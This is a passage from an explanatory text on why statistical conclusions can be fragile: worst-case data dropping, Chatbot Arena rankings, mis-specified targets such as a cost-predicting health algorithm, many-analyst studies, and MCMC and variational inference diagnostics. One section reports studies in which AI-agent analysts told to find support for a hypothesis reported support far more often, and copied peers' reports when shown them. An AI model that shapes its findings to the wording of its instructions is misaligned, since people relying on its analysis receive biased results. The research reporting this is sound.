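They give each observation n a weight wₙ. A weight of 1 keeps the observation, and a weight of 0 drops it. The estimate the analyst cares about, such as an average or the slope of a line, then becomes a function of all the weights, written φ(w). Dropping observations means jumping from 1 to 0, but the formula also accepts weights in between, so it is possible to calculate how fast the estimate changes when an observation's weight moves slightly away from 1. This rate of change, ψₙ, is the observation's influence. A first-order expansion assumes that the rate stays the same all the way down to 0 and that the effects of different observations add up:

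φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ (wₙ − 1) ψₙ

Here φ(1) is the original estimate, with every weight at 1. For a dropped observation, wₙ − 1 equals −1, so dropping it should change the estimate by −ψₙ. To lower the estimate as much as possible, the analyst sorts the influences, drops the few observations with the largest positive influences, and adds up the predicted changes. She then reruns the original analysis without those observations to get the exact estimate for that subset.

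For an average, she can do all of this by hand. The weighted average is the sum of the wₙxₙ divided by the sum of the wₙ. Its rate of change when all weights are 1 is

ψₙ = (xₙ − average) / N

where N is the number of observations. Suppose a study measures how much 1,000 households gained from some policy. The gains add up to €1,000, so the average is +€1, but one household gained €1,500. Its influence is (1,500 − 1)/1,000 = 1.499. The approximation predicts that without this household the average would be 1 − 1.499 = −€0.499. The exact answer is the remaining total of −€500 divided by 999 households, or about −€0.5005. One household in a thousand determines whether the policy seems to help or harm, and the approximation is wrong by less than a fifth of a cent.

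If the analyst drops k of N observations, the true change in an average equals the predicted change multiplied by N/(N − k), so dropping 1% of the data makes the prediction about 1% too small.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager applied the method to a study of health insurance. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could enrol in Medicaid, its public insurance for people on low incomes, and economists later compared winners with losers on seven measures of health. Insurance appeared to improve all seven. For most of them, dropping about 0.5% of the more than 20,000 people surveyed was enough to reverse the direction of the effect. For one measure, the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities, dropping 10 people (0.05%) made the result statistically insignificant.

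Removing those 10 people reduced the estimated benefit only from 1.32 days a month to 1.08, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant by the conventional threshold. Reversing the direction of the effect required removing 73 people. An expert should therefore check which conclusion changed, since a policymaker may care much more about whether insurance harms people than about whether a p-value crosses a threshold.

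### Why standard errors don't reveal this

Researchers usually report an estimate with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples of the same size. In the example, the €1,500 household alone makes the standard error at least €1.50. This is more than the average gain, so a careful analyst would already have doubted that the gain was real.

When influence is spread over many people rather than a few, a confidence interval can exclude zero even though dropping 1% of them would change the sign of the result. Suppose 10,000 households gained €1 on average, and their gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €40. The standard error is 40/√10,000 = €0.40, so the 95% interval runs from about €0.22 to €1.78. But the top 1% of a bell curve lies on average about 2.66 standard deviations above the mean. Dropping the 100 households with the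 largest gains therefore lowers the average by a little more than 0.01 × 2.66 × €40, or €1.06, which takes it just below zero.

Collecting more data doesn't make the result less sensitive to dropping a small share of it. With a million households, the standard error falls to €0.04 and the average gain is 25 standard errors above zero. Dropping the top 1% of households still takes the average below zero, because the top 1% of a larger sample is just as extreme and makes up the same share of the total. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the effect of dropping a fixed share of the data settles at a constant. The result of the data-dropping check depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between individuals, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager call the signal-to-noise ratio.

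The data in this example contain no errors or outliers, and the bell curve describes them perfectly, but the effect is small compared with the differences between households. Removing outliers beforehand is therefore not a reliable safeguard. In a Mexican study of cash payments to poor families, researchers had removed the highest consumption figures among the families' better-off neighbours, but the results for those neighbours were still much more sensitive to dropping data than the results for the poor families. In a large enough sample, a finding of no significant effect is always fragile, because dropping a fixed share of the data can make the effect significant.

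For these reasons, the three researchers advise against throwing out results that fail the check. They suggest treating such results as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. But the method picks the observations whose removal would change the result most, and no survey is likely to miss exactly those 73 people, so a result that fails may still hold next year. The method also only removes people, so it can't simulate a recession or a new kind of borrower that the records don't contain, and either could overturn a result that passes.

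Some set of observations always has the most influence, even in unremarkable data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether that set's influence is larger than would be expected by chance.

### Where the approximation fails

The expansion works well for averages because each observation has a simple effect on them. It can work less well for regression, which fits a line or a more complicated formula to the data. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) looked for realistic cases in which the method misses a small subset whose removal would reverse the conclusion.

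One example starts with 1,000 points scattered around a line with a slope of −1, then adds a single point a million units to the right and a million units up. This point changes the slope of the fitted line to nearly +1. Dropping it would reverse the conclusion, but the approximation, which estimates a point's influence from the effect of slightly reducing its weight, gives it almost no influence and picks an ordinary point instead. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the distant point, so slightly reducing that point's weight has almost no effect. The slope changes substantially only once the weight has fallen to around a billionth of its original value.

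Outliers in a group can also hide one another's effect on a fitted line. Huang, Burt and colleagues placed 10 points far from another 1,000, so that the slope was 0.52 with the 10 points and −0.99 without them. Dropping any one of the 10 changes the slope little, because the other nine remain. The approximation selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points to drop, and the slope stayed positive when the researchers refitted the line without them. Adding up the exact effects of dropping each point on its own failed in the same way.

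A simple remedy that passed all their tests is to drop the single most influential observation, refit the model, recalculate every influence, and repeat. This greedy method takes longer, but it uncovers the other outliers as the group shrinks. It can still fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows a case with five points in which the best three to drop don't include the most influential single point. A greedy search can't find those three because it drops that point first and never puts it back.

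Konrad and Kuschnig also found a fast and exact way to identify the worst set when the conclusion depends on one regression coefficient. Checking every set of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. The change from dropping a set equals the total pull of the dropped points on the slope, divided by the spread in the explanatory variable among the remaining points. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible change. It scores each point by adding its pull to the guess multiplied by the spread the point contributes, selects the highest-scoring points, and calculates the exact change from dropping them, which becomes the next guess. When the selection stops changing, it is the worst set of that size. If the analyst has first adjusted the data for other variables, the result is guaranteed only for the case where those adjustments stay fixed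 when points are dropped.

In all the failures above, the method misses a damaging subset that exists. If it finds one, the analyst can confirm it by rerunning the analysis without that subset, but finding none doesn't show that none exists. Freund and Hopkins found two published studies that had overlooked this difference. One, on imprisonment in the American South after the end of segregation laws, reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing at most 30 of 504 observations, less than 6%. The other, on political freedom and reported economic growth, put the minimum at 5%, but they needed to remove only about 3%. As far as anyone could show, both results are still sturdier than most of the Oregon ones, but their methods couldn't rule out an even smaller subset.

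### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. Two models answer a visitor's request, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank players from game results. The gap between two models' scores gives the probability that one beats the other, through the same formula that turned a borrower's total into a chance of repayment.

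In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the data-dropping check to 57,477 of these votes. Removing two of them, or 0.003%, moved the runner-up into first place. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the runner-up had lost both of the dropped votes to far weaker models. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for programming projects to put on a CV.

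Random deletion had a much milder effect. The researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 runs, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of them. On the other leaderboards they examined, the leader stayed the same in every run. An analyst who tested only random deletion would have called most of these leaderboards stable.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for chance. It uses the bootstrap to give each model a range of plausible scores and places one model below another only if their ranges don't overlap. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, was still enough to change which models shared first place.

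The most stable leaderboard was MT-bench, where expert judges compare answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader meant removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert judges and more demanding questions may explain the difference. MT-bench's leaders may also have been further apart because it compared only six models. Closeness clearly played a part on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had to remove 38 votes to unseat the leader after excluding every vote that involved the second-placed model, and 63 votes, still only about 0.1%, after excluding the second to fifth models.

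The models in these votes are long out of date, but the same ranking method would be just as fragile whenever the top two models are nearly equal. How much this matters depends on how the ranking is used. A company that picks either of two nearly equal models loses little if their order is wrong. But if its policy is to buy whichever model ranks first, two people's votes about Python and C++ could decide a large contract.

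## How can a real question be turned into the wrong mathematical one?

Even if the lender's 1,000 loans represented next year's applicants perfectly, a computer couldn't act on a goal as general as lending to people who will repay. In the formulation step, the analyst chooses a model and states exactly what the computer should estimate or minimise. She might ask for as few wrong predictions as possible, although the lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Even a perfect solution to that problem could lead the lender to make bad decisions.

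### Why analysts choose standard problems

Broderick and colleagues observe that researchers often swap a hard question for one that is easier to answer but further from what they want to know. Some of the reasons are practical. A new question may need a new model and a new way of fitting it, whereas any statistics package can estimate an average. Predictions are also easy to score, because the analyst can compare each one with what happened.

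Other reasons are social. *Strengthening trust in machine-learning models* (Turner, 2023) reports Broderick's view that analysts may favour methods they have spent a long time learning, and that peer reviewers may favour familiar methods too. Analysts also want to look objective. If an economist counted a dollar gained by a poor household as worth two dollars gained by a rich one, critics could accuse her of picking the weights to get the result she wanted. The ordinary average rarely draws this criticism, although counting every dollar equally is also a judgement.

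These habits have some merit. Many people know the weaknesses of a standard method, and its software has had years of testing. An analyst who writes her own method to answer exactly the right question may introduce a bug that does more harm than answering a slightly wrong question would have. But the question a standard method answers is sometimes very different from the real one.

### An average gain that most households don't share

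Suppose 100 households get access to small loans. Five gain $400 each, and the other 95 lose $10 each. The gains total $2,000 and the losses $950, so the mean gain is $10.50. A report that the loans raised incomes by $10.50 per household would be correct, even though 95 households are worse off.

Whether the mean is the wrong measure depends on the decision. If the government can tax the five winners and compensate everyone else, it should care about the total, and the mean is the total divided by 100. If it can't, and it wants most households to benefit, the share of households that gain (5%) or the median result (a loss of $10) is closer to its goal. Broderick and colleagues raise the possibility that microcredit has a positive average effect even if few people benefit.

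Average effects are also easier to measure than the number of households that benefit. Suppose two households with loans have incomes of $100 and $200, and two comparable households without loans also have $100 and $200. The average effect is zero. The loans may have changed nothing, or they may have raised one household's income from $100 to $200 and lowered the other's from $200 to $100. The trial can't distinguish these cases because nobody can observe the same household both with and without a loan. To find out how many households benefit, an analyst has to make and defend assumptions about what each would have earned otherwise.

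The form of the model matters too. Suppose a trial finds that loans add $50 to the income of households earning $500 a month. For a household earning $2,000, a model that adds a fixed amount predicts a gain of $50, while a model that adds a fixed percentage predicts $200. Both match the trial exactly. At least one is misspecified, meaning its form can't match the process that produced the data. The mismatch affects decisions about richer households but not decisions about households like those in the trial.

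### Errors that differ in cost

A loss function assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and the computer searches for the model with the lowest total penalty. The most common choice for yes-or-no predictions, called 0–1 loss, counts every error as 1, so a missed disease gets the same penalty as a false alarm.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model A classifies everyone as healthy and makes 20 errors, so it is 98% accurate. Model B detects 18 of the 20 sick patients but wrongly flags 80 healthy ones, so it makes 82 errors and is 91.8% accurate. Model A therefore scores better under 0–1 loss, even though it is useless for detecting the disease.

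If a missed disease is as bad as nine false alarms, model A's errors add up to 20 × 9 = 180 and model B's to 2 × 9 + 80 = 98, so B is better. Doctors don't need to agree on the number nine. Model B has 18 fewer misses and 80 more false alarms than model A, so it is better whenever a missed disease is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

How harmful each kind of error is also determines when to flag a patient. If p is the probability of disease and a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when p × m is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/(1 + m). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. An analyst who can supply well-calibrated probabilities can let the people who know how harmful the errors are choose the threshold, but if she supplies only a yes or no, she has already chosen it for them.

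### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide presentation of the study, the product reaches 70 million patients a year.

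Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients whom the software had given the same risk score, using measures such as the number of active chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness. The Black patients were considerably sicker, whereas the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

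The software went wrong because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who sees doctors less often, costs $7,000. A perfect prediction of cost ranks the second person lower, so more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, and tests of accuracy would not have revealed it. The researchers found it by comparing the score with a measure of health, which the software was not designed to predict. That measure was also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded conditions.

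Choosing what to predict involves both the data step and the formulation step. Somebody decides what to record, and an analyst later decides which recorded quantity the computer should predict. If a hospital has only bills, the problem is in the data step, and the hospital has to collect something new. If it has bills and diagnoses, as the researchers did, the analyst can choose a different target without collecting more data. In practice the two decisions influence each other, because analysts tend to predict what is already in the records. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient proxies that seem to work well may cause bias in many other settings.

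A reproducible analysis can also use a poor proxy. Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, gives the example of a study that estimated the age of ideas in medical research from the year in which words and phrases first appeared in print. By that measure, an old idea with a new name would count as new.

### Twenty-nine answers from one data set

These examples contain identifiable mistakes, but experts who make no obvious mistake also formulate the same question differently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. The records gave the number of matches and red cards for each of 146,028 player-referee pairs.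 Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, a ratio of 1.31 means that players with the darkest skin were about 31% more likely to receive a red card than players with the lightest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

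The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate was almost uninformative, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. The count of significant results is also misleading. One team counts as having found an effect because its estimate of 1.03 had a very narrow interval and was therefore significant. Another team's estimate of 1.28 was a much larger effect but was not significant.

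Some of the disagreement came from teams answering different questions. The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. Twenty teams adjusted for a player's position, and three adjusted only for the number of matches. If dark-skinned players more often played in positions that involve hard tackles, the unadjusted figure would include the effect of position. It would describe who receives red cards, while the adjusted figure would come closer to describing how referees treat similar players. None of the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or the ratings they gave each other's methods readily explained the differences in results.

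One data set can't show how common such disagreement is. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues took a random sample of 100 published studies, balanced across types, and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse one claim from each. According to UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Only 34% gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.2. But 74% reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

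The exact size of a published effect therefore deserves less trust than its direction. In *Same Data, Divergent Results*, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026) reports that the average effect fell from 0.73 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.49 in the reanalyses, possibly because researchers and journals prefer analyses that give large effects and the reanalysts had less to gain from finding them. Most of this evidence comes from attempts to explain behaviour rather than predict it. A lender can at least check its predictions against later repayments, but nobody will ever observe the true effect of skin tone on red cards.

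### When the analysts are AI systems

Recruiting hundreds of researchers is expensive, so several groups have used AI agents instead. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 automated analyses of three data sets, including the red-card records. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate so that all the agents would answer the same question, but the results still differed. In a survey of American voters, some analyses that passed an automated audit found that watching more television news goes with a tighter link between people's ideology and their policy views, while others found a looser link.

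The wording of the task also affected the answers. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than agents told that it was implausible. Describing the hypothesis as plausible had a much smaller effect. The auditor, itself a language model, rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to look for support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. A reader who sees one AI-written analysis therefore needs to know the instructions behind it and how many other analyses its author discarded. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs of the same model with the same settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

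Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show how a single word can involve an unstated choice of formulation. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for one American stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true because people can trade fewer shares for more money when the share price rises. The right measure depends on why someone wants to know the volume.

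Letting the agents review each other's work left the spread of answers almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread among agents using the same kind of measure, but mostly because they copied. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they have chosen the right formulation. They may also agree because they share a habit. In a check with another company's models, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, so someone who used only those models would hardly have known that dollars were an option.

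### Sensitivity and robustness

A single analyst can vary her own assumptions with much less effort. For the lender's new branch, a prior of 90% with the weight of 20 imaginary loans, combined with 15 repayments on 20 real ones, gave an estimate of 82.5%. That is below the repayment rate of roughly 85.7% at which gains of €100 per repaid loan cover losses of €600 per default. The analyst can give the prior more or less weight and see what happens.

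| Weight of the prior, in imaginary loans | Estimated repayment rate | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | −€40.00 |
| 20 | 82.5% | −€22.50 |
| 40 | 85.0% | −€5.00 |
| 50 | 85.7% | €0.00 |
| 100 | 87.5% | +€12.50 |

Sensitivity is how much the estimate moves when an assumption changes. The estimate here is fairly sensitive, since it moves by five percentage points between weights of 10 and 40. Robustness is the judgement that the movement doesn't alter the decision. If the analyst considers any weight from 10 to 40 reasonable, her decision is robust, because lending on these terms loses money throughout that range. If she also considers a weight of 100 reasonable, her decision is no longer robust.

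A small change in the estimate can also change the decision. Here, a weight of 49 gives an expected loss and a weight of 51 gives an expected profit. Low sensitivity is therefore not reassuring when the estimate is close to the point where the decision changes.

If the branch had made 200 loans and seen 150 repaid, the prior would need a weight of 500 to change the decision. But more data don't correct a model of the wrong form. Even with a million households in the loan trial, the analyst would still have to choose between adding a fixed amount and a fixed percentage for households richer than those in the trial.

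An analysis usually contains many choices. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every combination of the defensible options for each choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that the red-card researchers recommend this approach to people who lack the resources for many teams. Gao and Xiao automated it for ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A reader of that paper can therefore focus on whether the published definition is the right one. The percentages aren't probabilities that the conclusion is true, since the method counts every combination equally, even if several are nearly identical.

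The statisticians Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier combine such variations with a test of prediction in their predictability, computability and stability framework. Predictability requires a model to predict data that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Computability requires that people can carry out the calculations with the computing power and data they have. Stability requires the conclusion to hold under reasonable changes to the data and the model. The lender's analyst could fit several kinds of model, discard those that predict repayment poorly on other loans, and see whether the remaining ones agree about which applicants are risky. The prediction test applies only to the target she has chosen, however. A model of health-care cost could pass both the prediction and stability tests and still rank patients badly by need.

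### Checking what the model wasn't asked to report

An analyst can also generate artificial data from a fitted model and compare it with the real data. If the two differ in an important way, the model is missing something, even if the number she planned to report is correct.

Suppose the analyst describes the 100 households' gains with a bell curve. The best fit has a mean of $10.50 and a standard deviation of about $89. The mean, which is all she meant to report, matches the data exactly. But in data generated from this curve, about 45 households in 100 would lose money, whereas 95 actually did. The curve would also very rarely produce a gain as large as $400, and the real data contain five. From this comparison, she can see that a few households account for the whole average gain.

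The analyst has to choose which features to compare. If she had compared only the means, she would have found no fault. A failed check also doesn't identify the cause, because modern checks often test the model, algorithm and code together, as Broderick and colleagues note. A bug that put the wrong sign on some of the gains could also produce a mismatch. A model that passes the check may still answer the wrong question. For example, artificial data from a good model of health-care cost would look just like the real bills.

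### Who decides which models are reasonable?

Both the table of priors and the multiverse depend on someone's view of which options are reasonable. A sceptic can object that an analyst can make a result look robust by considering a narrow range of options, and that an opponent can make almost any result look fragile by considering a wide one. Bertran and colleagues concede that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on chosen standards.

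There is evidence for this objection. In the ten papers that Gao and Xiao examined, an AI agent applied a fixed set of rules to 1,857 possible choices and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the papers, it rated the published headline choice invalid, although the researchers and presumably the journal's reviewers had found it acceptable. Even a long list of options can be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues didn't fit their prepared list, and that one of these choices changed a conclusion.

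People's politics can also influence what they find reasonable. In a study published in 2022, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. Breznau and Borjas reanalysed the results and found that teams tended to choose methods that favoured their own views on immigration (*Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*). The average effect was small, but only teams with strong views used the most extreme combinations of methods. In the red-card study, by contrast, prior beliefs didn't readily explain the results, perhaps because fewer analysts had strong feelings about referees.

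The objection doesn't justify reporting a single model, because that is also a judgement about what is reasonable, and the narrowest possible one. Some choices can also be criticised on factual grounds. Several red-card teams adjusted for a player's club, but the records gave only his club at the time of data collection, while the red cards came from his whole career. Other analysts pointed this out, and the organisers asked those teams to rerun their analyses without adjusting for club.

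When a choice is a matter of opinion, the analyst can report the point at which the decision changes. For example, the lender's managers may disagree about how much the new branch resembles the old ones. The analyst can tell them that lending there pays off only if experience at the old branches should count as more than 50 loans' worth of evidence. Each manager can then apply their own view, and they can see exactly what they disagree about. This is harder when many choices interact, because there is no single number to report.

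Even a wide range of models can share one doubtful assumption. The 29 teams analysing the football data all counted red cards, because the organisers had set that as the outcome. A referee might treat players differently in the fouls he calls or the warnings he gives, and comparing the teams' results on red cards couldn't reveal that.

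## How can the algorithm or the code give a wrong answer to the right problem?

Suppose the lender's analyst has records that resemble next year's loans and a mathematical problem that matches the lender's goal. She still needs an algorithm that solves the problem and code that carries out the algorithm. If either is faulty, she gets a wrong number that may look as reasonable as the right one.

### Why analysts approximate the posterior

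For the new branch, the analyst found the posterior distribution by adding two sets of counts, a shortcut that works only for a few simple models. In general, she scores each possible repayment rate by multiplying how plausible the rate was beforehand by how probable the branch's records would be if the rate were true. She then divides each score by the total of all the scores to get probabilities.

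With one unknown, she can score 100 rates between 0 and 1 and add up the scores. But a model of 20 related branches has at least 20 unknowns, and trying only ten values for each gives 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that scored a million combinations a second would need about three million years to score them all.

Most of that work would be wasted. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) explains why by dividing the space of possible values into boxes. Suppose the range of each unknown is split into three equal parts, with the best value in the middle part. With one unknown, the middle box takes up a third of the space, but with 20 it takes up about one part in 3.5 billion. Scores are highest in that box, but it is so small that it adds almost nothing to the total probability. Far from the peak there is plenty of space, but the scores are practically zero.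 Nearly all the probability lies in a thin zone between the two, which the algorithm has to find.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't require a grand total. It moves at random from one set of values to the next, following a rule that makes it spend time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. The analyst records these sets of values, called draws, and treats them as a sample from the posterior. If a third of the draws put the branch's repayment rate above the break-even point of 85.7%, she estimates a one-in-three chance that lending there pays off.

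*MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) traces the idea to a 1953 paper on simulating molecules. The paper's rule, now called the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a random change and always accepts it if the score rises. If the score falls, the rule accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. The unknown total cancels out of this ratio. For the branch, the score of a repayment rate p is p³² × (1 − p)⁶. If the chain is at 80% and the proposal is 83%, the score rises and the chain moves. If the proposal is 75%, the new score is 0.48 times the old one, so the chain moves 48% of the time and otherwise stays at 80%.

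With many unknowns, large random jumps rarely land in the thin zone, so the algorithm rejects nearly all of them. Small jumps take a very long time to cross the zone. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists developed in the 1980s, uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that stay inside the zone. Betancourt compares this to putting a satellite into orbit, with the peak of the posterior as the planet and the slope as its gravity. The right sideways momentum keeps the satellite circling instead of falling onto the planet.

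*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes each move in three parts. The algorithm first gives the current point a random momentum. It then simulates the point's motion in many small steps, recalculating the slope at each one. Finally, it compares the total energy at the start and end, and the more they differ, the less likely it is to accept the new point. An exact simulation would keep the energy constant, so the algorithm would accept every new point, as *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011) notes. A very large energy error, called a divergence, is a sign that the small steps have failed to follow the shape of the posterior.

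### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

In theory, the averages from such a chain approach the exact answers as the run gets longer. Broderick and colleagues note that an analyst typically can't compute a bound on the error for a run of a particular length. She has to judge the accuracy of the draws from the draws themselves.

Analysts therefore run several chains and compare them. A statistic called R-hat is close to 1 when the chains differ from each other no more than each varies within itself. Neighbouring draws in a chain tend to be similar, so analysts also estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

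Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, shows how R-hat and effective sample size can both mislead. His target distribution has two equally probable humps, far apart. He started four chains in the same hump and ran each for 20,000 steps, but none reached the other hump, so they missed half of the distribution. In 30 repetitions, R-hat never rose above 1.0023, well within a common limit of 1.01, and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858, well above the 200 an analyst might ask for.

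Such an error could reverse the lender's decision. Suppose the new branch's repayment rate is equally likely to be near 90% or near 75%. The average is 82.5%, at which the lender would lose €22.50 per loan. If all the chains stay near 90%, their results match, and the estimate is a profit of €30 per loan.

Matsui Smola also proves that no finite list of such checks can certify that a chain has converged on its target. Each check compares an average from the draws with the value it should have, and some wrong distribution always matches every average on the list. The proof gives no estimate of how often chains fail in practice. Under some further assumptions, adding well-chosen checks reduces the largest error that could go unnoticed. Starting the chains far apart is also a sensible precaution. If some of the four had started in the other hump, their draws would have differed from the others',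 and R-hat would have been large.

R-hat can also raise false alarms. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) examines a problem in which the chains had nearly settled after 1,000 warm-up steps, but R-hat didn't consistently show this when the runs were short. An analyst who trusted R-hat would have thrown away usable draws.

### Variational inference

Variational inference is usually faster. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, and the algorithm searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the approximation's probability to the posterior's, averaged over the approximation. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the answer is exact if the family contains the posterior and the search succeeds. However,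 the families that analysts can handle seldom contain the posterior.

The most common family, called mean-field, treats all the unknowns as unrelated. Suppose the lender has two branches in a town with one big employer, and their profits are uncertain. Measured from the forecast in units of €10,000, each has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 0.9, because both depend on the employer. Using a formula that Margossian and Saul (2023) restate in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, the mean-field variance for each branch is

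1 − 0.9² = 0.19

instead of 1. This is how uncertain one branch's profit would be if the analyst already knew the other's exactly, which she doesn't.

The error comes from the measure of closeness, which heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has hardly any. The posterior forms a long, narrow diagonal ridge when the two profits are plotted against each other. An approximation without correlation can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it is narrow enough to fit within the ridge.

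A correct 90% interval for one branch extends 1.64 units either side of the forecast. The mean-field answer has a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44, so its interval extends only 0.72 units either side. That interval contains the true profit about 53% of the time, instead of the 90% the lender would plan for.

Margossian and Saul prove that for a normal posterior, this method never overstates the variance of any single unknown. For the other posteriors they tried, it sometimes overstated the variance but understated it on average. The error can grow with the number of unknowns. For example, if every pair of unknowns in a very large group has a correlation of 0.9, the method estimates each variance at about a tenth of its true value.

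Decisions often depend on combinations of unknowns, and the mean-field answer can understate or overstate the variance of a combination. It gives a variance of 0.38 for both the two branches' total profit and the difference between their profits. The true variances are 3.8 for the total and 0.2 for the difference, so the lender would be far too sure of its total profit and not sure enough about which branch does better.

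*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for predictions from a linear regression with normal errors and the same prior for every weight. For new cases that resemble the training data, the average predictive variance is at least as large as it should be. The training data constrain the combinations of weights that matter for typical cases, and mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty of those combinations. For cases spread evenly in all directions, it understates the variance on average. If the same holds for the lender's model, an analyst who tested it on ordinary applicants might conclude that its intervals were cautious, and then trust intervals that were much too narrow for unusual applicants.

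### Small divergences and large errors

The divergence in the two-branch example is about 0.83. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) note that divergences in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. They prove that the mean can still be wrong by any number of posterior standard deviations when the divergence is below 0.9, and that the variance can still be too small by any factor when the divergence is below 0.12.

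Their example for the variance compares a normal distribution with a posterior that has heavier tails, so extreme values are less rare. The approximation is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the posterior is a t-distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, which has variance 201. The divergence is still below 0.12, because it compares probabilities and does not account for how far away the extreme values are. A lender exposed to a very unlikely but ruinous loss needs to know about these extreme values.

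Huggins and colleagues therefore recommend the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If one version of this distance is at most 0.1, neither the mean nor the standard deviation can be off by more than 0.1. They also show how to calculate an upper limit on the distance from quantities that variational methods already produce.

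These limits can be very loose. *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) tested them on correlated normal distributions where the approximation had the right means but the wrong variances. The limits were too high by a factor of 10 to 1,000, which would have led an analyst to reject correct means. A popular warning statistic, k-hat, also marked the approximation as unreliable. Huggins and colleagues had found the opposite failure, in which poor approximations had reassuring k-hat values. The 2023 paper proposes separate checks for the mean and the variance, so an analyst who needs only the mean can check that alone.

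### Simulation-based calibration

An analyst approximates a posterior because she doesn't have the true one, so she can't compare the two. But she can simulate data from known parameter values. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a general test. For the new branch, the test would run as follows.

1. Draw a "true" repayment rate at random from the prior, say 93%.
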